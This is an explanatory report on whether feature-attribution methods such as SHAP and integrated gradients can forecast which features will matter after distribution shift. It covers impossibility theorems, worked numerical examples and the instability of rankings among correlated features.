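# Feature attribution under distribution shift: can SHAP and integrated gradients show which features will matter?

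## Attribution, distribution shift and the question between them

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Such a model takes an input made up of features, such as an applicant's income and age or the pixels of an image, and returns a number, such as a probability of default. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to that output. SHAP and integrated gradients (IG), both published in 2017, are two of the best-known methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, alarms in intensive care and cancer diagnosis among their applications.

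The data a model receives in use seldom match its training data. After a hospital buys a new scanner or customers change their habits, a feature that hardly affected the output during development may begin to dominate it. Developers would like to identify such features beforehand, and whether attribution scores can help depends on what the scores measure.

### How the two methods compute a contribution

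SHAP takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, note how much the expected output changes when feature j has its turn, and average that change over every possible order. For p features:

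φⱼ = (1/p!) Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {j}) − v(S_R) ]

The sum runs over all p! orders R of the features, and S_R is the set of features that come before j in R. The value function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties they considered desirable. Their proof takes v as given, but a model has no obvious output when some of its input features are unknown.

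There are two common ways to fill in the absent features. The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], draws them from cases that match the input on the features present. The marginal or "interventional" value function draws them from a background distribution, regardless of the features present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and then approximated it by assuming independent features. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the most common implementation uses the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

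A small example shows how marginal and conditional SHAP differ (calculated for this report). Suppose the model f = x₁ ignores a second feature x₂, and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Marginal SHAP gives x₁ and 0. Conditional SHAP gives x₁ − ρx₂/2 and ρx₂/2, so the unused feature receives credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people, where conditional SHAP assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not contain it.

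Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the application. When they reset loan applicants' features to the average in the order of their SHAP scores, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. When they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes the conditional version for requiring a further model of how the features depend on one another, and the marginal version for evaluating the model on combinations outside the data distribution. The marginal version seems better suited to questions about a fixed model under shift, since a conditional score can rise merely because two features have become more correlated.

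Integrated gradients start from a baseline input x′, for instance a black image, and follow the straight line from there to the input x. In the definition of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the attribution of feature j is:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moved. Bilodeau and colleagues also average the result over a distribution of baselines, which makes IG directly comparable with SHAP. The gradient at x alone is not enough, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero on the flat part, although the feature accounts for the whole rise.

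Both methods are complete (IG under mild smoothness conditions), meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives the attribution it would have had in its own function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that together these properties limit what anyone can infer from the attributions about a model's behaviour near an input.

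The methods can disagree despite these properties. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Counterexamples later appeared to their claim that IG is the unique method of its kind, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of axioms that do single it out.

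### Kinds of shift

Here p is the training distribution, q the new one, x the inputs and y the label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from coughs, trained on recordings from quiet hospital rooms and then released as a phone app. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) reports that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospitalisation for COVID-19 after the Omicron variant arrived.

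Definitions of concept shift vary a little. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the term only when the input distribution stays the same, whereas Lyu and colleagues do not require this. The looser definition is more practical because real shifts are often mixed.

The problem is harder when the new inputs do not overlap with the old. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual definitions of concept shift then fail, because there is no old p(y|x) to compare with the new one. Both that paper and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) address this by pairing old inputs with new ones and comparing labels within the pairs. They choose the pairs through optimal transport, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement. This makes concept shift definable once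 data from after the shift are available, but it cannot give a developer evidence, before the shift, about labels in a region with no training examples.

### A feature whose influence grows fifty-fold

The model f = x₁ + 5x₂ has independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0. In the training data, the standard deviation is 1 for x₁ and 0.02 for x₂. Lundberg and Lee showed that for a linear model with independent features, SHAP reduces to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. IG averaged over the same background gives the same result. A feature's influence is its mean absolute attribution over a stated data distribution. A normal variable lies on average 0.798 standard deviations from its mean, so influence here equals coefficient × standard deviation × 0.798. The shift raises the standard deviation of x₂ to 1 and changes nothing else. The figures are this report's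 own calculations.

| Feature | Gradient | Deviation in training | Influence on training data | Deviation after shift | Influence on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | 3.99 |

The influence of x₂ has risen fifty-fold and the ranking has reversed, though no parameter of the model has changed. The original score was correct, because x₂ moved the output very little on the training data. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly. Influence combines the model's sensitivity to a feature with how much the feature varies, so a low score can mean either that the model is insensitive to the feature or that it is highly sensitive to a feature that barely varied. A third feature with a coefficient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 would also have scored 0.08 in training, and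 its standard deviation would have had to increase fifty-fold, to 50, for its score to reach the same 3.99.

The plain gradient is 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so it ranked x₂ first throughout. Its success as a forecast here depends on the units. If we record x₂ in hundredths, its coefficient falls to 0.05 and the gradient ranks x₁ first, although every influence in the table stays the same. A gradient measures the response per unit, but not how many units the feature will move.

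Measured influence also depends on the choice of background. Suppose that x₂ keeps its standard deviation of 0.02 but its mean moves from 0 to 1. Its influence on the new data is 5.0 against the training background, which compares new cases with old ones, but still 0.08 against a background drawn from the new data, which compares new cases with each other. A claim that influence has grown is therefore incomplete unless the background is stated.

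### What "matters more" can mean

The fifty-fold rise concerns the outputs of a fixed model. Someone who says a feature matters more after a shift may instead mean that it causes more of the model's error, or that a model retrained on the new data relies on it more. These quantities can move in opposite directions.

If the labels in the example also follow y = x₁ + 5x₂, both before and after the shift, then the wider spread of x₂ multiplies its influence by fifty but adds no error. If instead the inputs keep their training distribution while the true coefficient of x₁ falls from 1 to 0, the fixed model's outputs and SHAP values stay the same, but its mean squared error rises by 1. A retrained model would drop x₁, the feature that causes all of this new error.

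Mougan Navarro considers a related case in which two features swap coefficients in the true relation, while the distributions of the inputs and of the labels stay the same. A fixed model's attributions cannot reflect the swap. A retrained model's attributions do, but retraining requires new labels. Lyu and colleagues study the error directly. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model fixed and uses labelled new data to fit a correction that involves as few features as possible. The features in the correction are those that account for the lost performance.

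Covariate shift alone can also produce error when the training data left some coefficients imprecisely estimated. With 10,000 training examples and label noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is 0.01 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ (again my own arithmetic). Misestimating the x₂ coefficient by 0.5 adds errors of typical size 0.01 on the training data, too small to notice, and 0.5 after the shift. The model's learned sensitivity is therefore least trustworthy for features that barely varied in training.

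In experiments with image networks, a feature's measured influence was a poor guide to the errors it caused. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. On test images where the watermark carried no information, the network with the misleading training set dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 in AUROC (a measure of discrimination on which chance scores 0.5), while the network trained on evenly spread watermarks stayed at 0.89. The attributions hardly differed between these two networks. The choice of training set explained 2% of the variation in the relative importance that IG gave to the watermarked area, while the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 70%. Watermarked areas received about twice the average importance, even in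 networks trained without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly follow the visual salience of the test image. Part of the effect may simply come from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use an all-zero baseline, and the factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) in the IG formula then grows with a pixel's brightness. The inverted-colour runs fit this explanation. When low numbers encoded bright pixels, the watermark lowered the area's share under GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and under IG in two of the three training settings. Either way, a jump in a feature's attribution after a shift is weak evidence that the feature is doing harm.

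### Before the shift and after it

Attribution can be used prospectively, to predict from scores computed before a shift which features will matter after it, or retrospectively, to explain what changed using data from after the shift. The retrospective task is easy in the linear example, because computing SHAP on the new inputs, which requires no labels, shows that x₂'s attribution has risen from 0.08 to 3.99.

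Predicting which features will matter takes more information than the training scores provide. The scores of 0.80 and 0.08 are compatible with a future in which x₂ spreads to a deviation of 1, one in which x₁ spreads to 50 and reaches an influence of 39.9, and one in which nothing happens. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know how far each feature will move and how the model will respond. Querying the model outside the training range can show how it responds, but how far the features will move has to come from domain knowledge or an assumed scenario, as in bank stress tests.

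For this reason, success at one task is not evidence of success at the other. A study that computes SHAP before and after a real shift, and finds the difference informative, supports only retrospective use. To support prospective use, researchers would have to record a ranking of the features before the shift and then compare it with the growth in influence they later measure. The ranking would also have to beat a simple alternative, such as ordering the features by how unstable they had been in the past. Such studies are harder to carry out, and most methods for explaining shift do not attempt the prospective task. Nearly all the approaches that Lyu and colleagues review start from data already collected from the new domain. The exception, by Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), tests a model before any shift occurs, but the analyst must specify in advance which variables will shift.

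## What the theorems rule out

SHAP, integrated gradients and the plain gradient compute their scores from a model's values or gradients at a limited set of inputs. So two models that agree around all of those inputs receive identical scores, however much they differ elsewhere.

When the inputs and the baseline both come from the training data, the gradient, IG and marginal SHAP all evaluate the model inside a box whose sides run from the smallest to the largest training value of each feature. The gradient uses only the input itself, IG uses points on the lines between the input and the baseline cases, and marginal SHAP uses new combinations of feature values that each occurred in training. The model's behavior outside the box therefore doesn't affect any score.

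The models x₁ and x₁ + 5·max(0, x₂ − 1) differ only when x₂ exceeds 1. As in the linear two-feature example, the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and training standard deviations of 1 and 0.02. An x₂ of 1 is therefore fifty standard deviations from the mean, and no realistic training set would contain a higher value. On training data, the second model's gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, and SHAP and IG give x₂ practically nothing. At an input with x₂ = 3, however, the second model's extra term equals 5 × (3 − 1) = 10, and SHAP and IG against the training background both attribute all 10 to x₂.

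If the standard deviation of x₂ rises to 1, about 16% of new inputs lie beyond the threshold. Measured against the training background, the influence of x₂ on the shifted data is then 0.42, roughly half that of x₁, while in the simpler model it is still zero. A developer could not have told from the training scores which of the two models she had. This case is worse than the linear one, where the gradient showed a sensitivity of 5.

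The extra term is a single ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks that outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. Without weight decay, gradient descent does not adjust a first-layer unit that is inactive on every training example, so a trained network can easily retain such units.

The argument applies when a user can only query the model inside the box and has no other knowledge of it. It can fail when the user knows more. For example, anyone who reads the formula will notice the threshold, and anyone who knows that a model is linear can extrapolate from the training data.

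### Any score, any local behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a less obvious result about the model's behaviour near the input being explained. A user has the attributions at an input x and wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves by up to δ in either direction. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would raise or lower her chance of acceptance, a task known as algorithmic recourse. A radiologist may ask whether the model responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

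They treat such a question as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis the output follows some curve g⁰ over the interval, for instance a rising one. Under the alternative it follows another curve g¹, for instance a falling one. F⁰ and F¹ are the sets of models with these behaviours. A test h takes the attributions Φ(f) and returns the probability with which the user rejects the null hypothesis. Two quantities measure how good the test is:

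specificity = inf over f in F⁰ of [1 − h(Φ(f))]

sensitivity = inf over f in F¹ of h(Φ(f))

Specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. The infimum, or greatest lower bound, means that a test is scored only on its performance for the least favourable model in the set. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects with a fixed probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, which sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

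The theorem needs two assumptions. First, feature j can vary continuously around x, and the baseline puts some probability outside the interval. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the interval is enough. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that follow the given curve inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, while linear models do not.

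Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour. For every number φ and every curve g, the class contains a model that follows g near x and for which every complete and linear method gives feature j the attribution φ.

The proof constructs such a model. Let the output depend on feature j alone, through a function fⱼ. Completeness and linearity then leave only one possible attribution:

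Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where X follows the baseline distribution. The local curve fixes the first term. The second is an average over the whole baseline, and one can move it to any desired value by changing the slope of fⱼ outside the interval.

For example, let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, with x = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The three models below differ near x and bend at 0.3, where the interval ends.

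| Output up to 0.3 | Slope beyond 0.3 | Output at x = 0.1 | Mean output on the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.16 | 0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| x | −6.35 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| −x | −9.98 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 1 |

An attribution of 1 is thus compatible with an output that is flat, rising or falling near the input. The main theorem follows in a few lines. Choose one model from F⁰ and one from F¹ with the same attributions. The test must return the same probability h for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h. Hence

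specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and no test based on the attributions can guarantee more than random guessing does. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Without further assumptions about the model, that inference is invalid.

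Earlier impossibility results were narrower. As Bilodeau and colleagues summarise them, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that no complete method can be "weakly dependent" on the input, a property that requires the method's output for a piecewise linear model to depend only on the model's weights. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that continuous attribution methods can fail at recourse for inputs near a model's decision boundary, where the right advice changes direction. The newer theorem covers recourse at any input if the model class is rich enough.

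The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient can perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive models if the movement is small enough, and that complete and linear methods still fail at this task. The required radius depends on the model, because it comes from the limit that defines a derivative. For any fixed radius, some differentiable function has zero gradient at x but rises steeply within that radius. The guarantee therefore extends to a whole class of models only if something limits how quickly their gradients can change.

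Failures also occur in model classes too simple for the theorem to cover. Bilodeau and colleagues consider one-feature models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at the input x = 1, with a baseline on which Xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2, a = 1 and the baseline has mean zero and an average X² of 0.75, the output is 0 at x = 1 and averages 0.75 over the baseline. The attribution is therefore −0.75, although the slope at x = 1 is +1.

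The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline mean is zero, and the result depends on it. A baseline consisting of the single point 0.8 meets the stated condition for n = 2, but the signs then disagree only about 2% of the time, because 0.8 is close to 1 and the attribution nearly measures the local slope. The same method can therefore be reliable or unreliable on the same models, depending on the baseline.

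### Trained networks on ordinary data

A worst-case theorem does not show whether networks trained on real data resemble the constructed ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three were image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and computed attributions for 20 test examples per dataset.

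To find out how a network really behaved, they made 20 copies of each example and moved one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. For the recourse task, they recorded whether the output was higher on average after upward or downward moves. For the spurious-feature task, they recorded whether the output varied more than a cut-off, the 80th percentile of the variation on 100 other examples. They then compared the attribution with 40 different thresholds to check whether it predicted these answers.

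SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs around the input). They too failed in many cases. On images, every method was near chance. Results were similar for ranges of movement from 1% to 50%. For IG, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

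The tabular results are more persuasive than the image results. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and SHAP was approximated by blocking out groups of pixels at a time. Few people want to know the effect of one pixel, so these results are weak evidence about attributions to a larger region such as a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the gradient did better on tables because the networks trained on them can be quite simple. If so, the success of a local method depends on the model's simplicity, which users would have to establish separately.

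All of these tests made small changes to one feature at a time on familiar data, and none tested the networks under distribution shift.

### From one input to a new distribution

Attributions can still describe an output correctly despite the theorem. Problems arise when a user treats an attribution as the effect of changing a feature. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction between attribution and causal analysis. They argue that most methods compute quantities relative to a reference distribution, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and the data even more rarely satisfy.

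A correct description of the model can also mislead readers about the data, even when the model is linear. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, IG, LIME and gradients all give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose that x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise, and the label is the signal. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts the label perfectly and relies on x₂, even though x₂ by itself is not associated with the label. If the noise in x₁ no longer matches x₂ after a shift, the model makes errors, but the marginal SHAP values of x₂ have the same distribution as before.

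The proof covers marginal SHAP and IG. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. They also consider only a user who has attributions at a single input, and attributions at several inputs can reveal more. For a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, subtracting the SHAP value at xⱼ = 0 from the one at xⱼ = 0.2 cancels the baseline average and leaves fⱼ(0.2) − fⱼ(0). That difference distinguishes all three models in the table above, although two direct evaluations of the model would have done so too.

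Applying the theorem to distribution shift takes an additional step. The theorem fixes a model's behaviour near one input and varies it elsewhere on the baseline, whereas a forecast of influence growth starts with known behaviour on the training data and must predict behaviour on inputs that may arrive later. If the expected movement is large, the theorem's first assumption may not hold. In the hinge example, an interval of radius 3 around x₂ = 0 contains every value of x₂ that a finite training set would include, so the baseline has nothing outside the interval and the theorem does not apply.

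The query argument fills the gap if two conditions hold. First, the class of plausible models must contain two that agree wherever the attribution method evaluates them but differ elsewhere. Second, the shifted distribution must put probability on the region where they differ. The two models then have identical attributions on the training data, but a feature's influence after the shift can differ between them by any amount. Neither condition is unusual for a neural network whose inputs move outside their old range.

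Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including IG and KernelSHAP (a common way of estimating SHAP values), all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, they also prove that for each such method there is some neighbourhood where its attributions fail to match the model. A shift may move the data into such a neighbourhood, but the proof doesn't show how likely that is.

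The argument does not apply to shifts that only change the proportions of familiar cases. Suppose a feature has an attribution of 4 in 2% of the training cases and 0 in the rest, so its influence is 0.08. If those cases make up half of the new data, its influence against the old background rises to 2. The developer already had the scores needed to calculate this, but she could not see the large ones from the mean alone. She would still have to guess the new proportions, but looking at each feature's largest attributions as well as the mean helps with shifts of this kind.

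Shifts that combine familiar feature values in new ways are an intermediate case. When two features are correlated, marginal SHAP evaluates the model on pairs of values that rarely occur together, so its scores depend partly on behaviour that would matter if the correlation broke. But each score mixes that behaviour with the model's behaviour on other inputs, and a user cannot easily separate the two.

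### Repeated queries and their cost

For questions about a defined region, Bilodeau and colleagues propose a direct method: evaluate the model there many times. They assume a Lipschitz bound L, meaning that the output changes by at most L per unit of movement. In their version of the spurious-feature task, an irrelevant feature leaves the output at zero, and a relevant one raises it to at least ε somewhere in an interval of length δ. If the output reaches ε at some point, the bound keeps it above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. A randomly placed query therefore finds a positive output with probability 2ε/(Lδ). A user who rejects the null hypothesis on finding any positive output has specificity 1 and, after n queries,

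sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When p features move together, the probability of success per query falls to (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark covering ten pixels, with L = 1, a movement of 5% and an output change of 1%. In this case 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and they estimate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. By the same formula, one feature requires five evaluations and twenty features require about 210 million. They also prove that no query strategy can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case unless it uses knowledge of the model.

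The estimate of 20,000 random queries holds only if the whole neighbourhood of the peak lies inside the sampled region. If the output peaks in a corner of the region, only half of the neighbourhood lies inside along each feature, and the probability that a query lands in it falls from 0.4¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰. Reaching 90% sensitivity then takes about 22 million queries. A regular grid avoids this problem. Three evenly spaced values per feature put every point in the region close enough to a query, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations are certain to find the effect, and testing ten features remains feasible.

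The Lipschitz bound alone does not exempt SHAP or IG from the impossibility result. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof still works when every model in the class satisfies such a bound. Querying the model in the region the user cares about makes the difference.

The method needs few model evaluations when a developer is worried about only one feature. In the hinge example L is 5, and with x₁ held fixed, eight evenly spaced values of x₂ between 0 and 3 are enough to detect any change of 1 or more in the output. But she has to choose the range from 0 to 3, and she needs a trustworthy value for L. Detecting effects that appear only when many features move together again takes exponentially many evaluations.

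*The Query Channel* (2026) derives a related limit for LIME and KernelSHAP, which query a model on randomly masked inputs. If the explanation a user wants contains more information than the queries can provide, no procedure can recover it reliably, even when a simple and valid explanation exists.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers complete and linear methods and particular questions about a model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask the more general question of whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model beyond the prediction.

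They begin with a class F of models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the prediction f(x₀) leaves only the models that give the same output at x₀. Learning the explanation as well leaves only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second set has a strictly smaller Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

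Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A set that can fit almost any labelling scores high, and a recipient who knows that the model belongs to such a set learns little about other predictions.

Excluding a few models is not enough. The gradient of a depth-three decision tree is zero everywhere except on the tree's boundaries. A zero gradient at x₀ therefore excludes only the trees with a boundary there, and the remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set did. An explanation that only repeats the prediction also fails, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

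Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation: gradients, marginal SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. Anchors are rules describing a box of inputs that mostly share the label of x₀, and counterfactuals are inputs with a different label from x₀.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with small, steep wiggles | linear functions; functions with bounded gradients that change at a bounded rate; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
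| Marginal SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | single trees of bounded depth; functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of bounded depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that is merely some point with another label | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of bounded depth; Lipschitz functions, if the output at the counterfactual is known |
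| Counterfactual that is provably the nearest | – | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The gradient fails on rich classes because one can give a function any gradient at x₀ by altering it only in a tiny neighbourhood, without changing its value at any other sampled point. SHAP needs a different proof because the SHAP values at x₀ depend on the model across much of the input space, through the overall average of f and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample with leaves small enough to avoid all points that share a coordinate with x₀, and still have whatever average the SHAP values require. Knowing the SHAP values therefore doesn't restrict which labels the tree can fit.

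SHAP fails even on sums of one-feature trees, because a SHAP value at one point does not constrain a tree of unlimited depth at any other point. This happens even though each SHAP value for these models equals the feature's own function minus its average, which is hard to improve on as an attribution.

In another example, two features are always equal in the data. Marginal SHAP still evaluates the model on inputs where they differ, so changing the model's outputs on those inputs can change the SHAP values, even though no real case would have such inputs. Two models that make identical predictions on all the data can therefore have different SHAP values.

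Explanations become informative again if we either restrict the class of models, for instance by bounding the depth of trees or the rate at which gradients change, or add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a bound on how fast it changes within that distance of x₀. The gradient alone is not informative for the class of all functions with bounded gradients, but it becomes informative with this addition. Exact anchors and provably nearest counterfactuals are also informative because they guarantee the label throughout a region. Under distribution shift, the size of the region is decisive, because the guarantee does not cover new inputs outside it.

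The positive results are weaker than they may look. Any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not measure how much the recipient learns. Function classes can be ordered by how fast their gradients may change, from linear functions to all differentiable functions, but it is unknown where in this range gradients stop being useful in practice. The result for shallow trees covers only a single tree, whereas popular tabular models add up hundreds of them. Günther and colleagues prove nothing about IG, which they say "might behave differently" because its paths cross larger regions of the input space.

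One could object that a local explanation should only give the reasons for one decision, not reveal the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that all the practical algorithms compute their explanations by probing the model at other inputs, so the explanation and the model's behaviour at those inputs must constrain each other. This reply seems right for anyone who wants to use attributions to forecast which features will matter, since such a forecast is about other inputs. It is less convincing against someone who only wants to explain how one output differs from a baseline average.

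No one seems to have published a direct reply to Bilodeau and colleagues or to Günther and colleagues. Later work has mostly looked for other limits of feature attribution. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines limits on feature rankings when the features are collinear.

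## Correlated features and equally good models

A feature ranking can be unreliable even if the data never change. Retraining a model with a new random seed, or on a slightly different sample of the same data, can produce a model that predicts just as well but relies on other features. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene-expression measurements. Three train–test splits each produced a classifier with a perfect F1 score, but the top-ranked genes differed substantially between splits.

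A group of models that perform almost equally well is known as a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), Leo Breiman brought the idea into statistics in 2001. For a class of models F with loss L and best model f*, the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is the extra loss one is willing to tolerate.

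### Two near-copies of one signal

Suppose two sensors measure the same normally distributed signal z, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each adds independent error of variance 0.01, so the readings x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99. The label is z plus noise of variance 1. After training, the second sensor fails and returns random readings unrelated to z, with the usual mean and variance. In a worse failure, their standard deviation also rises to 3.

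| Model | Influence of x₁ and x₂ on training data | Squared error in training | Squared error after the failure | Influence of x₂ after the worse failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ | 0.80 and 0 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0 |
| B: x₂ | 0 and 0.80 | 1.010 | 3.010 | 2.39 |
| C: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 1.005 | 1.505 | 1.20 |

No realistic test on the old data would distinguish these models. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Marginal SHAP correctly gives the models different scores because they use different sensors. In the milder failure, model B's error triples, but the influence of x₂ stays at 0.80 because x₂ varies as much as before.

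Because the two sensors are correlated, moving weight from one to the other barely raises the training error. Starting from model C, moving a weight of t from x₂ to x₁ raises the error by t² × Var(x₁ − x₂), which is 0.02t² here. For uncorrelated features with the same variances, the increase would be about a hundred times as large. With 1,000 training examples, the difference between the two weights in a least-squares fit has a standard error of about 0.45. A fit could easily give weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and is just as likely to give 0.3 and 0.7. With a million examples, the standard error would fall to 0.014. Either weight would still be equally likely to be the larger one, but the difference would hardly matter.

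Conditional SHAP removes most of the disagreement. It gives model A influences of 0.41 and 0.40, model B 0.40 and 0.41, and model C 0.40 for each sensor. But a developer who saw only these scores would have little idea which model would fail if the second sensor failed.

### A short proof and its premise

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, presents this instability as a theorem about rankings. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution to j is larger. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. "Complete" here does not mean that attributions add up to the output.

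The proof needs only models A and B. A complete ranking must put one sensor on top, say x₁. If the ranking is stable, it also puts x₁ on top for model B. But B's attribution to x₂ is larger, so a ranking faithful to B must put x₂ on top, a contradiction. If the ranking puts x₂ on top instead, the same contradiction arises with model A.

The proof applies to any two models whose attributions rank the features differently, whether or not the features are correlated or the models are accurate. The premise that *good* models differ in this way needs separate support, and the preprint gives a symmetry argument for it. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model leaves its loss unchanged and exchanges their attributions. Every model that gives the two features unequal attributions therefore has an equally good counterpart that ranks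 them in the opposite order, and a training procedure that favours neither feature produces each order half the time.

The symmetry argument also applies to uncorrelated features, although the preprint lists zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem. Correlation mainly determines how large the gap between the two attributions can become with little loss of accuracy. For their order to flip often, the features must also be about equally important. In the preprint's Lending Club data, borrowers' age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped because age contributed about three times as much.

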